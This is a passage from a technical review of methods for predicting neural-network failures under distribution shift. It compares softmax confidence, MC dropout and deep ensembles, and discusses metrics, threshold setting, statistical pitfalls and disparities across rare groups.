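For the corrupted digits, S₁ is 2 × 0.96 × 0.48 / 1.44 = 0.64. But S₁ has a serious flaw as a measure of safety. It penalizes every rejection, even of a wrong answer, so a perfect monitor scores the same as no monitor. Without a monitor, accuracy is 0.74 and the acceptance rate is 1, so S₁ is 0.85. A perfect monitor would have a supervised accuracy of 1 and an acceptance rate of 0.74, so its S₁ would also be 0.85.

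Weiss and Tonella also give a weighted version, S_β, which can favour accuracy. With β = 0.5, the perfect monitor scores 0.93 and using no monitor scores 0.78. Reporting supervised accuracy and acceptance rate separately avoids the problem altogether.

### The F3 score and false alarms

Driving studies usually count alarms instead of accepted predictions, so precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The F3 score combines it with recall, the share of failures caught, and puts much more weight on recall because a missed failure can mean a crash:

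F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall).

Grewal and colleagues report a precision of 22% and a recall of 96% for MC dropout in extreme weather, which gives an F3 score of 2.112 / 2.94, or about 0.72. For SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor, they report a precision of 72% and a recall of 95%, which gives 6.84 / 7.43, or about 0.92. Their published F3 scores are 71% and 92%. The published MC dropout score differs slightly from the calculated one because they averaged the scores from three time windows.

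The two monitors caught almost the same share of failures, and F3 makes the difference in false alarms look modest. Precision converts directly into false alarms per correct alarm:

false alarms per correct alarm = (1 − precision) / precision.

This is about 3.5 for MC dropout and 0.4 for SelfOracle, a ninefold difference.

A useless monitor can also have a high F3. One that raises an alarm in every time window has a recall of 100%, and its precision equals the share of windows that precede a failure. Its F3 is 0.91 if that share is half and 0.53 if it is a tenth. Published F3 scores should therefore come with the score of such a monitor for comparison.

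Precision on a test set full of failures is a poor estimate of precision on the road. A monitor that catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe windows has a precision of 95% if half of the windows precede a failure. If one in a thousand does, its precision is about 2%, or some 50 false alarms for every correct one. The false alarm rate, the share of safe windows with an alarm, doesn't depend on how common failures are, so engineers can use it to recalculate precision for the conditions they expect.

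### Setting a threshold without failures

Engineers rarely have a representative sample of the failures a system will meet. Weiss and Tonella argue that the threshold should therefore depend only on false alarms in ordinary validation data. The driving studies follow this principle by fitting a statistical distribution to ordinary scores:

1. Record the monitor's scores in ordinary conditions.
2. Fit a distribution to them.
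3. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate ε.
4. Set the threshold at the point that a share ε of the fitted distribution exceeds.

Stocco and colleagues fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers. They chose it because a reconstruction error averages many squared pixel errors. If each pixel error follows a bell curve, the total is approximately Gamma-distributed. Its density is

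f(x) = β^α x^(α − 1) e^(−βx) / Γ(α),

where α controls the shape, β the scale, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability one. Maximum likelihood selects the values of α and β under which the recorded scores are most probable.

In one of the paper's examples, α was 15 and β was 392, so the mean score, α/β, was 0.038. A 5% false alarm rate requires a threshold of about 0.056, and a 1% rate about 0.065.

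The errors were computed on the autoencoder's own training images. Fresh recordings of ordinary driving are safer, because an autoencoder usually reconstructs its training images better than new ones, so a threshold based on training images may be too low.

With plenty of data, engineers could skip the fitted curve and use the score that 5% of the recordings exceed. The curve becomes useful for very small false-alarm rates, where it is also harder to check. Grewal and colleagues tried rates as low as one in 100,000. With one-second windows, that is one false alarm in about 28 hours, so a few hours of recordings aren't enough to check the curve at that rate.

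A false-alarm percentage also needs to be converted into a frequency over time. Stocco and colleagues counted false alarms in three-second windows, so a 5% rate means roughly one false alarm per minute of ordinary driving, which few drivers would tolerate.

### When ordinary conditions change

A threshold gives the intended false alarm rate only under the conditions in which engineers recorded the scores. Suppose haze increases every reconstruction error, but the car can still steer safely. With the Gamma distribution above and the 1% threshold, an increase of 0.01 raises the false alarm rate to about 6%, and an increase of 0.02 raises it to about 24%.

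Stocco and colleagues saw the same problem with SelfOracle. With a 5% target, its false alarm rate rose from 4.6% in normal conditions to 11.9% in changed ones. With a 1% target, the rate rose from 0.2% to 5.2%, or from one false alarm in about 25 minutes of driving to roughly one a minute.

Internal methods can also reject more correct answers than intended. On the corrupted digits, softmax confidence rejected 38% of correct answers with a threshold meant to reject 10%. Some increase is reasonable because the network had become less reliable, but 10% was no longer an accurate estimate of the rejection rate.

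One remedy is to update the monitor as conditions change. *Confidence-driven weighted retraining for predicting safety-critical failures in autonomous driving systems* (2022) tests this in the Udacity simulator and reports far fewer false alarms, while the monitor could still predict failures several seconds ahead. But if the new data include conditions in which the network drives badly, the updated monitor may classify them as normal, so engineers should first check the network's performance in any condition they add.

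### Choosing thresholds for unknown threats

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested whether tuning a monitor's threshold on a few available kinds of failure prepares it for others. Like Guérin and colleagues, they used two network designs, three image collections and nine threats, made up of unseen classes, altered photographs and adversarial images. Combining these with four monitors (softmax confidence, the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box) gave 216 cases.

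In each case, the test set contained ordinary images and one target threat. Dang and colleagues chose the threshold using separate images, which they assembled in four ways:

- ordinary images only;
- ordinary images and the target threat;
- ordinary images and the other eight threats;
- ordinary images and all nine threats.

They also needed a criterion for choosing thresholds. They began with F1, which weights precision and recall equally, but in 116 of 864 runs the resulting threshold rejected every test image. If the network misclassifies 80% of the tuning images, rejecting all of them gives an F1 of 0.89. They then tried balancing the numbers of errors and correct predictions before computing F1. As an alternative, they used the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct predictions accepted, which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

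Tuning the threshold on ordinary images and the target threat worked best. Adding the other threats made the result worse, and once those were present, including the target threat made no significant difference. When the target threat is unavailable, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on ordinary images alone, using the geometric mean. This scored higher on the geometric mean than tuning on the eight other threats using balanced F1, and the two approaches were level on F1.

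Dang and colleagues examined one case in which more examples of failure hurt, and found that the mixed threats spread out the scores of both right and wrong predictions. Some altered images looked very unusual but the network still classified them correctly, while some adversarial images looked almost normal and caused errors. A threshold that suited this mixture therefore worked poorly for the target threat.

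These results cast doubt on the common practice of splitting the test set and tuning the monitor on one part, which amounts to knowing the threat in advance. Dang and colleagues found that monitors performed worse without this knowledge. Their statistical tests compare ranks across the 216 cases, so they show which approach tends to perform better but not by how much.

Their results also qualify the advice to fix a false alarm rate. A threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions in the tuning set gave fewer false alarms than one based on the geometric mean, as intended, but it had lower recall and scored worse on both balanced measures. However, using the geometric mean requires some labelled errors on ordinary images. The classifiers in this study made plenty, since their accuracy was between 73% and 93%. A fixed false alarm rate may be the only option for a steering network that completes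 every ordinary lap, because there are no errors to label.

### Mistakes that invalidate a comparison

The most damaging mistake is to choose thresholds or settings using the test failures. If researchers try 63 equally good settings, and chance varies each measured score independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top-scoring setting will on average look nearly 5 points better than it is. Grewal and colleagues tried 63 combinations of dropout rate and number of runs, and reported each monitor at the confidence level that gave it the best F3 on the test drives. Their results for MC dropout are probably somewhat optimistic, because its score fell at stricter levels. Ensembles did well at every level, so the choice of level matters less for them. Shin and Kim avoided the problem by choosing every setting on ordinary images and keeping those settings fixed for all the altered images.

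Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so three seconds at 12 frames per second gives 36 images but hardly more information than one. The test drives used by Grewal and colleagues contained 380,717 images but only 265 failures. If a monitor caught 95% of 265 independent failures, the margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points. Treating every image as a separate test of recall would wrongly shrink that margin to less than 0.1 points. There may be fewer than 265 independent failures, since a car can leave the road repeatedly at the same bend. Evaluators should keep each drive entirely in the tuning data or entirely in the test data, and resample whole drives when they estimate uncertainty.

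Averages over unlike conditions can hide the result that matters most. Across all their tests, Grewal and colleagues give MC dropout an average F3 of 76% and SelfOracle 75%, with no significant difference. The separate scores look nothing like a tie:

| Test | MC dropout | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 71% | 92% |
| Moderate weather | 67% | 76% |
| Faulty networks in sunshine | 90% | 57% |

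An engineer worried about snow would choose a different monitor than an engineer worried about bad training. The best monitor may also differ for rare groups, so they need separate scores.

Training a network only once can also make the wrong method look best. Traub and colleagues averaged most of their results over five training runs, and used ten for one medical dataset. They also drew 500 bootstrap samples (random resamples of the test images, with repeats allowed) to see whether the ranking of methods depended on which images were in the test set. The spread between training runs matters as well as the average, because an engineer will usually deploy the network from just one run.

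When two monitors have similar scores, evaluators need a confidence interval for the difference. They can compute the difference on each bootstrap sample, using the same images for both monitors, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. If that range includes zero, the evaluation hasn't shown which monitor is better. Traub and colleagues instead applied a significance test to the 500 bootstrap samples. That test treats them as separate observations, so drawing more samples can make even a tiny difference look significant.

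Testing many pairs of methods also makes false positives more likely. Thirteen methods form 78 pairs, so about four pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level even if all the methods were equally good. Traub and colleagues used the Holm correction, which requires the smallest of the 78 p-values to be below 0.05/78, the next below 0.05/77, and so on until one fails.

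## Comparing dropout, ensembles and softmax under distribution shift

Softmax confidence, MC dropout and deep ensembles often predict a classifier's failures about equally well, even on altered images. Ensembles are most often the best of the three, but much of their advantage comes from giving more accurate answers. Dropout and ensembles predict failures better than softmax confidence when their repeated predictions disagree about inputs that a single network gets confidently wrong.

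### The early comparisons

The view that ensembles work best under distribution shift comes largely from a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, which *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) summarises. Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on images with increasing blur, noise or changes in colour saturation. The uncertainty estimates got worse as the corruption grew, but those of ensembles held up best, and five members were enough. Adjusting the confidences after training worked on familiar images but failed under even a mild shift.

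That comparison mainly measured accuracy and the quality of the probabilities, and better-calibrated probabilities don't necessarily rank errors better. The 2019 result is therefore good evidence for using an ensemble's probabilities under shift, but weaker evidence for using an ensemble as a monitor. Diet and colleagues also review a second classification benchmark, in which ensembles led only slightly and no method's uncertainty rose enough as the shift grew. They also describe a regression benchmark that produced no clear ranking of the methods.

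Weiss and Tonella tested the methods as monitors in 2021 and reran all their experiments for an extended version in 2022. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, European traffic signs and ImageNet. For the first three, they trained ensembles of 50 networks. For ImageNet, they used eight existing networks, so they could test softmax and dropout but not ensembles. They set each threshold to reject about 10% of correct answers on ordinary images.

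The table gives their results on corrupted images. In the last three columns, the first number is the accuracy of the accepted predictions and the second is the share accepted. Dropout and ensembles use the averaged confidence.

| Task | Single network's accuracy, ordinary and corrupted | Softmax | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97%, 76% | 96%, 49% | 96%, 49% | 96%, 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82%, 82% | 89%, 82% | 90%, 83% | 93%, 83% |
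| Traffic signs | 79%, 78% | 97%, 70% | 98%, 65% | 99%, 63% |
| ImageNet | 74%, 50% | 75%, 54% | 76%, 52% | Not tested |

The corruptions hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, so those two rows provide little information about distribution shift. On digits and ImageNet, where accuracy fell by more than 20 points, the methods performed almost equally.

The ensemble's clearest lead was on CIFAR-10, and most of it came from higher accuracy before monitoring. The single network misclassified about 18 of every 100 corrupted images, and the ensemble about 13. Monitoring removed roughly half of the errors in each case, leaving about 9 for the single network and 6 for the ensemble.

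Weiss and Tonella also ranked every combination of method and score by S₁, their combined measure of accuracy and acceptance. The ensemble's variation ratio had an average rank of 2.8 across the three tasks with ensembles, while all the softmax, dropout and other ensemble scores averaged between 6.1 and 7.6. This lead is partly an artefact of S₁, which penalises even correct rejections. The variation ratio's coarse values also make its threshold imprecise. On corrupted digits, it accepted 65% of predictions, of which 91% were correct, so about 6 errors per 100 images got through, compared with about 2 for softmax confidence.

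Small differences in these results deserve little weight. The tables don't include the spread between training runs, and where the accuracy of accepted predictions was low, it was also most sensitive to the length of training and the number of dropout runs or ensemble members. Weiss and Tonella conclude that the choice of monitor isn't critical. They recommend ensembles when resources allow and consider softmax a reasonable compromise otherwise.

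The FD-Shifts benchmark of 2022 covered more kinds of failure, including ordinary errors, changes in appearance and unseen classes. Softmax confidence did best overall. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) reviews that benchmark and a medical one by Bungert and colleagues (2023), which used skin images, chest X-rays, microscope images and lung scans. On the medical benchmark, softmax confidence averaged over dropout runs had the best mean performance, but no method consistently beat plain softmax, and the results varied with the dataset and the kind of shift.

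### Dropout and the number of classes

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then ran a larger comparison of their own, in which dropout did better on tasks with more classes. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They tested each classifier on its ordinary test set and eight sets of unfamiliar images. For each set, they report the best AUGRC they obtained with 50 dropout runs and the best without.

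| Training data | Test sets on which dropout did better |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1 of 9 |
| CIFAR-100 with broader classes | 5 of 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 5 of 9 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 9 of 9 |

Dropout made AUGRC 16% worse on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but 6% better on ordinary TinyImageNet images and 1% to 3% better on the unfamiliar collections. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that dropout captures epistemic uncertainty that matters more in complex tasks.

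The number of classes may not be the cause. If it were, dropout should have helped less with broader, and therefore fewer, CIFAR-100 classes, but its record stayed at five out of nine. TinyImageNet also differs from CIFAR-10 in its images and difficulty, and averaging many dropout runs may simply have produced more accurate answers.

AUGRC can't rule that out. In the tests with unfamiliar images, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier discarded the familiar images that the network got wrong, so a more accurate network keeps more correct answers in the test and has a lower overall share of errors. If a test starts with 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar images, raising accuracy on the familiar ones from 60% to 62% improves the AUGRC of a perfect monitor by about 2.5%, which is as large as most of dropout's gains on unfamiliar images. Each published figure is the best of several training methods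 and scores, and is reported without the spread between training runs, so the consistency across nine test sets is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

Softmax confidence and closely related scores were among the best at predicting errors on ordinary images for both designs tested, a convolutional network trained from scratch and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Under stronger shifts, other kinds of score performed best, and these differed between the two designs.

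### How strong the softmax baseline is

Dropout and ensembles have to beat a baseline that is already good at finding ordinary errors. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured this on 56 networks, all with the ResNet-50 design and all trained on ImageNet, but with different training recipes. They tested 21 detectors that need only one trained network, so dropout and ensembles were not among them. These are average AUROC values in percent for three of the detectors:

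| Detector | Wrong from right answers on familiar images | Unfamiliar images from right answers | Unfamiliar images from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

GRAM, which uses statistics of the features in many layers, was excellent at recognising unfamiliar images but no better than guessing at finding errors on familiar ones. Softmax confidence was about as good as the other methods at separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones. Its low figure in the last column counts against it in an OOD test, but a failure predictor should give high uncertainty to both unfamiliar images and misclassified familiar ones.

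The training recipe affected which detector worked best. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in OOD detection results, much more than either the network or the detector alone. Several detectors performed best on the standard recipe, which their inventors probably used to develop them. A comparison of dropout and ensembles on one recipe may likewise not hold for others, and most published comparisons use only one or a few recipes.

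### Brain signals, where dropout led

Dropout's clearest recent success is on electrical signals recorded from the scalp. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) studied networks that recognise imagined movements from these signals. A brain–computer interface can use such a network to turn an imagined hand movement into a command. If the user imagines a movement the network has never learned, every answer it can give is wrong, so the system should ignore the input.

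Mulder and colleagues trained a separate network for each participant on three of four movements and tested whether its uncertainty rose on the fourth. They repeated this with each movement left out in turn. Dropout used 50 runs and the ensemble had five members. The table gives the median AUROC, with the range covered by the middle half of the results in brackets:

| Dataset | Participants | Softmax | Dropout | Ensemble |
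|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNCI2014 | 9 | 0.55 (0.09) | 0.60 (0.12) | 0.54 (0.10) |
| Schirrmeister2017 | 12 | 0.55 (0.23) | 0.74 (0.15) | 0.58 (0.23) |
| Stieger2021 | 62 | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.68 (0.12) | 0.69 (0.13) |

Dropout scored 0.071 higher than softmax on average (standard error 0.010) in a statistical model that accounted for repeated results from the same person. The ensemble scored only 0.014 higher than softmax, and the difference was not statistically significant.

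Dropout's average lead gives the three datasets equal weight, but the lead varied widely between them, with model estimates of 0.042, 0.154 and 0.015. Most of it comes from the second, the Schirrmeister dataset, in which 12 people made real movements instead of imagining them. In the largest dataset, dropout and the ensemble were practically level. The cause of the large gap in the Schirrmeister dataset is unclear, and it may not recur in new recordings.

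This was also an OOD test, so flagging errors on the three familiar movements did not count as a success, even though such errors are common in noisy recordings. Mulder and colleagues blame this noise for the poor results overall, because a familiar movement can produce as much uncertainty as an unfamiliar one. Detection generally worked better for participants whose familiar movements the network recognised well. For some participants, however, the network was excellent at recognising familiar movements, but its uncertainty was worse than guessing at detecting the unfamiliar one.

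### Why averaging often changes little

Dropout or an ensemble can change every confidence without improving failure prediction. Suppose averaging 20 dropout runs lowers the confidences of three frames from 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70 to 0.95, 0.82 and 0.64. Their order stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change.

Averaging improves error prediction only when it moves wrong answers below right ones in the confidence ranking. If five networks gave the first frame's answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30, the average would be 0.65, and the frame would drop from first place to last. That is an improvement if the answer was wrong. When most errors already have low confidence, few frames need reordering. This may be why softmax, dropout and ensembles came within 0.2 points of one another at predicting errors on the medical images with rulers and annotations.

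For a network that outputs a number, it is possible to work out exactly what disagreement measures. Let y be the correct steering angle, f_m the prediction of member m, and f̄ the average of the M predictions. Each member's error splits into its distance from the average and the average's own error:

f_m − y = (f_m − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members removes the cross term, because the distances from the average add up to zero. This leaves

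(1/M) Σ_m (f_m − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (1/M) Σ_m (f_m − f̄)².

The left side is the average squared error of a single member. The last term is the ensemble's variance, so the members' disagreement equals the error that averaging removes. The remaining term, (f̄ − y)², is the ensemble's own squared error, which the variance doesn't include.

If the correct angle is 0 degrees and an ensemble's three members predict 3, 4 and 5, the variance is 0.67 and the ensemble's squared error is 16. If they predict −1, 0 and 1, the variance is still 0.67 but the error is zero. A monitor based on variance would score the two frames the same. It can predict failures only if the members tend to disagree more on inputs where their average is wrong.

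### When disagreement tracks error

A test on simulated medical-style data shows how much this can vary. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (Doyle, 2025) trained networks to estimate how much a treatment changes a particular person's outcome. Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without treatment, so Doyle generated data in which the true effect was known. He then measured the rank correlation between each method's variance and its actual error, which is 1 if the variance ranks the errors perfectly and 0 if it ranks them no better than chance.

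| Shift | Dropout | Five-member ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.45 ± 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Moderate | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Mild | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.04 |

Doyle's explanation is that under strong shift the ensemble members learned different functions where data were scarce, so they disagreed most where they made errors. Under the milder shifts, they probably learned nearly the same function, and the little disagreement that remained was unrelated to their errors. Dropout kept some of its signal because it still perturbs the network even when separately trained copies agree.

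The results fit that explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because each level of shift used a different formula to generate the data. The shape of the function therefore changed along with the strength of the shift. The ensemble results also have no margins of error. A cleaner test would keep one formula and vary only the strength of the shift.

Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, gives a more detailed example of an ensemble whose members agree on a wrong answer. Its networks predicted how a steel bumper beam bends in a collision, to save engineers from running a 15-minute simulation for each design. Chavare ran 90 simulations with different steel thicknesses, trained the networks on 85 and tested them on the other five. Chavare did not deliberately choose unusual designs for the test.

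Each method predicted the movement of one point on the beam at 101 moments, with a band of two standard deviations on either side. If the errors followed a bell curve, a well-calibrated band would contain the true value about 95% of the time.

| | Dropout | Ten-member ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.50% | 2.89% |
| Moments at which the band contained the true value | 100% | 42.2% |
| Average width of the band | 13.75 mm | 7.65 mm |

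Nine of the ten ensemble members had errors between 2.45% and 2.50%. The tenth had trained badly and had an error of 6.69%. In two of the five test cases, all the members agreed closely, and the true value lay outside their band about 95% of the time. In the other three, the badly trained member widened the band enough to contain the true value about two thirds of the time. The ensemble's uncertainty therefore depended heavily on one failed training run.

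Chavare concludes that only dropout gave trustworthy uncertainty estimates. That is fair for an engineer who needs a safe margin around a prediction, but the dropout bands are probably wider than necessary, since their coverage was 100% against a target of 95%. The coverage figures are also very uncertain because there were only five test cases and the 101 moments within each crash are closely related.

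However, coverage doesn't measure how well a method predicts failures. Dropout's bands had nearly the same width in all five cases, from 12.6 to 15.3 mm, so they could hardly distinguish easy cases from hard ones. The rank correlation between a case's band width and its error was 0.2 for dropout and 0.7 for the ensemble. Five cases are too few to establish that the ensemble ranks failures better, particularly as the badly trained member increased both the ensemble's band width and its average error. But they do illustrate that the method with the better safety margin can be worse at ranking cases by error.

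### Where to apply dropout

Dropout results also depend on which layers use dropout. Doyle's networks had shared early layers followed by separate output layers for treated and untreated people. Under strong shift, the uncertainty estimates had a correlation with error of 0.53 with dropout in the shared layers alone, compared with 0.45 with dropout everywhere. Dropout in the output layers alone gave a correlation of about −0.05, so including those layers had weakened the estimates. Dropout in the shared layers alone was also better under moderate shift (0.34 against 0.21), but dropout everywhere was slightly better under mild shift.

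Diet and colleagues found something similar in cropped images of traffic. They compared five-member ensembles with 20 runs of several dropout variants, using three network designs. Dropout in the feature-extraction layers worked better for distortions such as rain, while dropout in the last layers worked better for fog and unusual objects. With well-chosen layers, dropout performed nearly as well as an ensemble and required much less computation. However, the right layers depend on the shift, which engineers may not know beforehand.

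### Whether the ensemble's lead comes from accuracy

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe and colleagues argued that a single larger network can reproduce the benefits of an ensemble. On their account, an ensemble does better on unfamiliar data mostly because it is more accurate on familiar data, and disagreement between its members adds little further benefit. If they are right, an engineer could train one larger network, monitor it with softmax confidence, and run it once per frame instead of running several networks.

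Weiss and Tonella's results fit this argument quite well. Their ensemble was clearly ahead as a monitor on CIFAR-10, where it was also four or five points more accurate than the single network. On digits, it was no more accurate, and with averaged confidence it was not ahead as a monitor either.

Later evidence suggests that OOD detection doesn't always improve with accuracy. Across the 56 networks of Krumpl and colleagues, detection improved with accuracy only up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard training recipe. The rank correlation was 0.38 up to that level and −0.08 above it. Some modern recipes raise accuracy by discouraging very high class scores, which can make familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart. These networks were all the same size, so the result doesn't contradict the claim that a larger network can match an ensemble, but accuracy gained through a different training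 recipe may not improve the monitor.

In all three brain-signal datasets, the ensemble recognised familiar movements slightly better than a single network, but it did not detect unfamiliar ones significantly better. Across participants, however, better recognition usually went with better detection, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for ensembles in the largest dataset.

Doyle's result under strong shift is the best evidence here that disagreement between ensemble members can matter apart from accuracy. The ensemble's variance ranked its errors with a correlation of 0.83, which higher accuracy alone wouldn't produce. The task was regression with a region of sparse data, where the members could differ. For classifiers, the experiments here give more support to accuracy as the main cause. The explanation may vary by task, and researchers can measure which one applies.

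### Predicting a tie and checking for one

An ensemble and a single network are likely to perform about equally when the single network's errors mostly have low confidence, or when training leads every member to the same solution, as in the crash simulations. Members that all start from the same pretrained network probably differ less than members trained from scratch. Adding members won't help with a mistake that all the training data lead them to make, such as relying on the hedge beside every "give way" sign. A difference in performance is more plausible when the shift moves inputs into a region with little training data and the members make different predictions there.

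Engineers can test this cheaply before they train a full ensemble. They need labelled images from a condition that they left out of training, such as rain, and one extra copy of the network trained from a different random starting point:

1. Run both networks on the rainy images.
2. Collect the first network's confident answers, meaning those above the softmax threshold.
3. Among the wrong ones, count how often the second network gives a different answer.
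4. Do the same among the right ones.

Suppose the sign network makes 40 confident errors and gives 600 confident correct answers. If the copy repeats 34 of the errors and disagrees with 12 of the correct answers, rejecting every disagreement would catch 6 errors and cause 12 false alarms. In that case, an ensemble is unlikely to be a much better monitor than softmax. If the copy repeats only 10 of the errors, training more members is worthwhile. The copy's confidence may also fall without its answer changing, so a borderline result requires the full comparison.

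The full comparison separates better ranking from better answers by changing one thing at a time. Here is an invented example with 1,000 rainy signs, in which every monitor rejects the 200 most uncertain predictions:

| Source of the answers | Source of the uncertainty score | Errors before monitoring | Errors rejected | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Single network's softmax | 200 | 110 | 90 |
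| Single network | Ensemble | 200 | 115 | 85 |
| Ensemble | Ensemble | 160 | 100 | 60 |

The ensemble reduces the accepted errors from 90 to 60. Of the 30 errors avoided, 5 are due to ranking the same answers better and 25 to using the ensemble's answers as well. Engineers can add a row for dropout in the same way, and they should repeat the table for several training runs, since a difference of 5 errors could easily be chance. With a result like this one, they should also test a single larger network with softmax confidence.

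## Testing on rare classes and groups

A network learns nothing about conditions that are missing from its training data, and it often learns the wrong thing about rare ones. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) discusses networks that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

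A monitor that compares images with the training data may accept an X-ray of a sick patient without a tube, because healthy patients don't have one either. The same kind of monitor can also reject rare inputs that the network handles well. For example, the choice of k in a nearest-neighbour monitor can determine whether it accepts images with rain, regardless of how well the network handles them.

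### Scoring each group separately

Suppose a test set has 900 sunny frames and 100 rainy ones, and the sign network misreads 45 of the sunny frames and 30 of the rainy ones. A monitor then gives these results:

| | Sunny | Rainy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before monitoring | 45 of 900 (5%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 75 of 1,000 (7.5%) |
| Errors caught | 40 of 45 (89%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 50 of 75 (67%) |
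| Correct readings rejected | 60 of 855 (7%) | 20 of 70 (29%) | 80 of 925 (9%) |
| Errors among accepted readings | 5 of 800 (0.6%) | 20 of 70 (29%) | 25 of 870 (2.9%) |

In rain, the monitor discards 30 out of 100 readings but barely changes the error rate, even though the last column looks respectable. Rejecting rainy frames at random would have done about as well. Without the number of correct readings rejected, a reader might think that a lower threshold would solve the problem.

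Pooling also distorts AUROC. The 75 errors and 925 correct readings form 69,375 pairs, and only 3% of those compare a rainy error with a correct rainy reading. Another 37% compare a rainy error with a correct sunny reading, and a monitor can rank all of these pairs correctly just by detecting rain. A monitor that scored every rainy frame above every sunny one, but ordered frames randomly within each group, would have an AUROC of 0.66 on the pooled data and 0.5 within each group.

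A per-group evaluation therefore goes as follows:

1. Assign each test input to a group before looking at any results.
2. Run the network and the monitor with the threshold that the deployed system will use.
3. For each group, report the four rows of the table and the AUROC within the group.
4. Give an interval for every percentage.

The Wilson interval suits small groups better than the usual margin of error. If the monitor catches a share p of n errors, the interval is

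(p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the rainy errors it runs from 19% to 51%, and for the sunny ones from 77% to 95%. The monitor is almost certainly worse in rain, but it might catch a fifth of the rainy errors or half of them. Even if a group has five errors and the monitor catches all five, the interval still starts at 57%.

Narrowing the rainy estimate to within about ten points would take about 85 rainy errors, which would require about 285 rainy frames. An ordinary driving sample would need about 2,850 frames to include that many. The formula assumes independent errors, but errors from the same drive tend to be related, so a sample with many frames from each drive would need to be larger.

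### How rejection can widen the gap between groups

The invented monitor makes the network's error rates more unequal. The rate in rain is 6 times the rate in sunshine before monitoring and about 46 times afterwards. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in real data, using photographs of faces and birds, chest X-rays, online comments and pairs of sentences. In each dataset, they grouped examples by the correct label and a misleading attribute, such as fluid on the lung with or without a chest tube or other device. They then raised the confidence threshold and tracked the accuracy of the accepted predictions in each group.

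Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst group behaved differently:

- On the face photographs, where the task was to classify hair colour, it fell as the threshold rose. The more confident the network was about someone in that group, the more likely it was to be wrong.
- On the birds, X-rays and comments, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
- On the sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% when the network answered only half of the cases. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

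Most of these results use softmax confidence, and MC dropout gave similar ones.

To judge how much of the gap comes from the monitor, Jones and colleagues built a reference that accepts the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the monitor, but accepts the same proportion of each in every group. In the rain example, the monitor accepts 845 of 925 correct readings and 25 of 75 errors. The reference would therefore accept about 64 correct rainy readings and 10 rainy errors, for an error rate of 14% instead of the monitor's 29%. On the real datasets, softmax confidence did substantially worse than this reference in the worst group.

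The explanation uses the margin of each prediction, which is its confidence if the prediction is right and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. A threshold of τ removes every prediction with a margin between −τ and τ. Jones and colleagues prove that if the margins follow a common type of symmetric distribution, which includes the bell curve, raising the threshold improves accuracy when the network is right more than half the time and reduces it when right less than half the time.

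Suppose both groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1. In a common group with a mean margin of 1.5, the network is right 93% of the time, and a threshold of 1 raises its accuracy to 99%. In a rare group with a mean of −0.5, it is right 31% of the time, and the same threshold lowers its accuracy to 18%. Most of the rare group's correct answers have small margins, so the threshold removes most of them. Real margins are often skewed, which is probably why thresholds sometimes lowered accuracy even in some of the worst groups that started above 50%.

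The first thing to check is therefore the network's accuracy in each group without monitoring. If the network is usually wrong about a group, a stricter confidence threshold is likely to worsen its results for that group, and the problem has to be fixed in training. Jones and colleagues tried group DRO, which trains the network to reduce the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. The groups then had similar accuracy before monitoring, and rejection improved all of them at similar rates, although small gaps remained on the birds and X-rays. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which many datasets lack.

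### Failure prediction on long-tailed data

In a long-tailed dataset, a few "head" classes have most of the examples and many "tail" classes have few. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested failure prediction on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. In the CIFAR-10 version, the largest class has 5,000 images and the smallest has 50.

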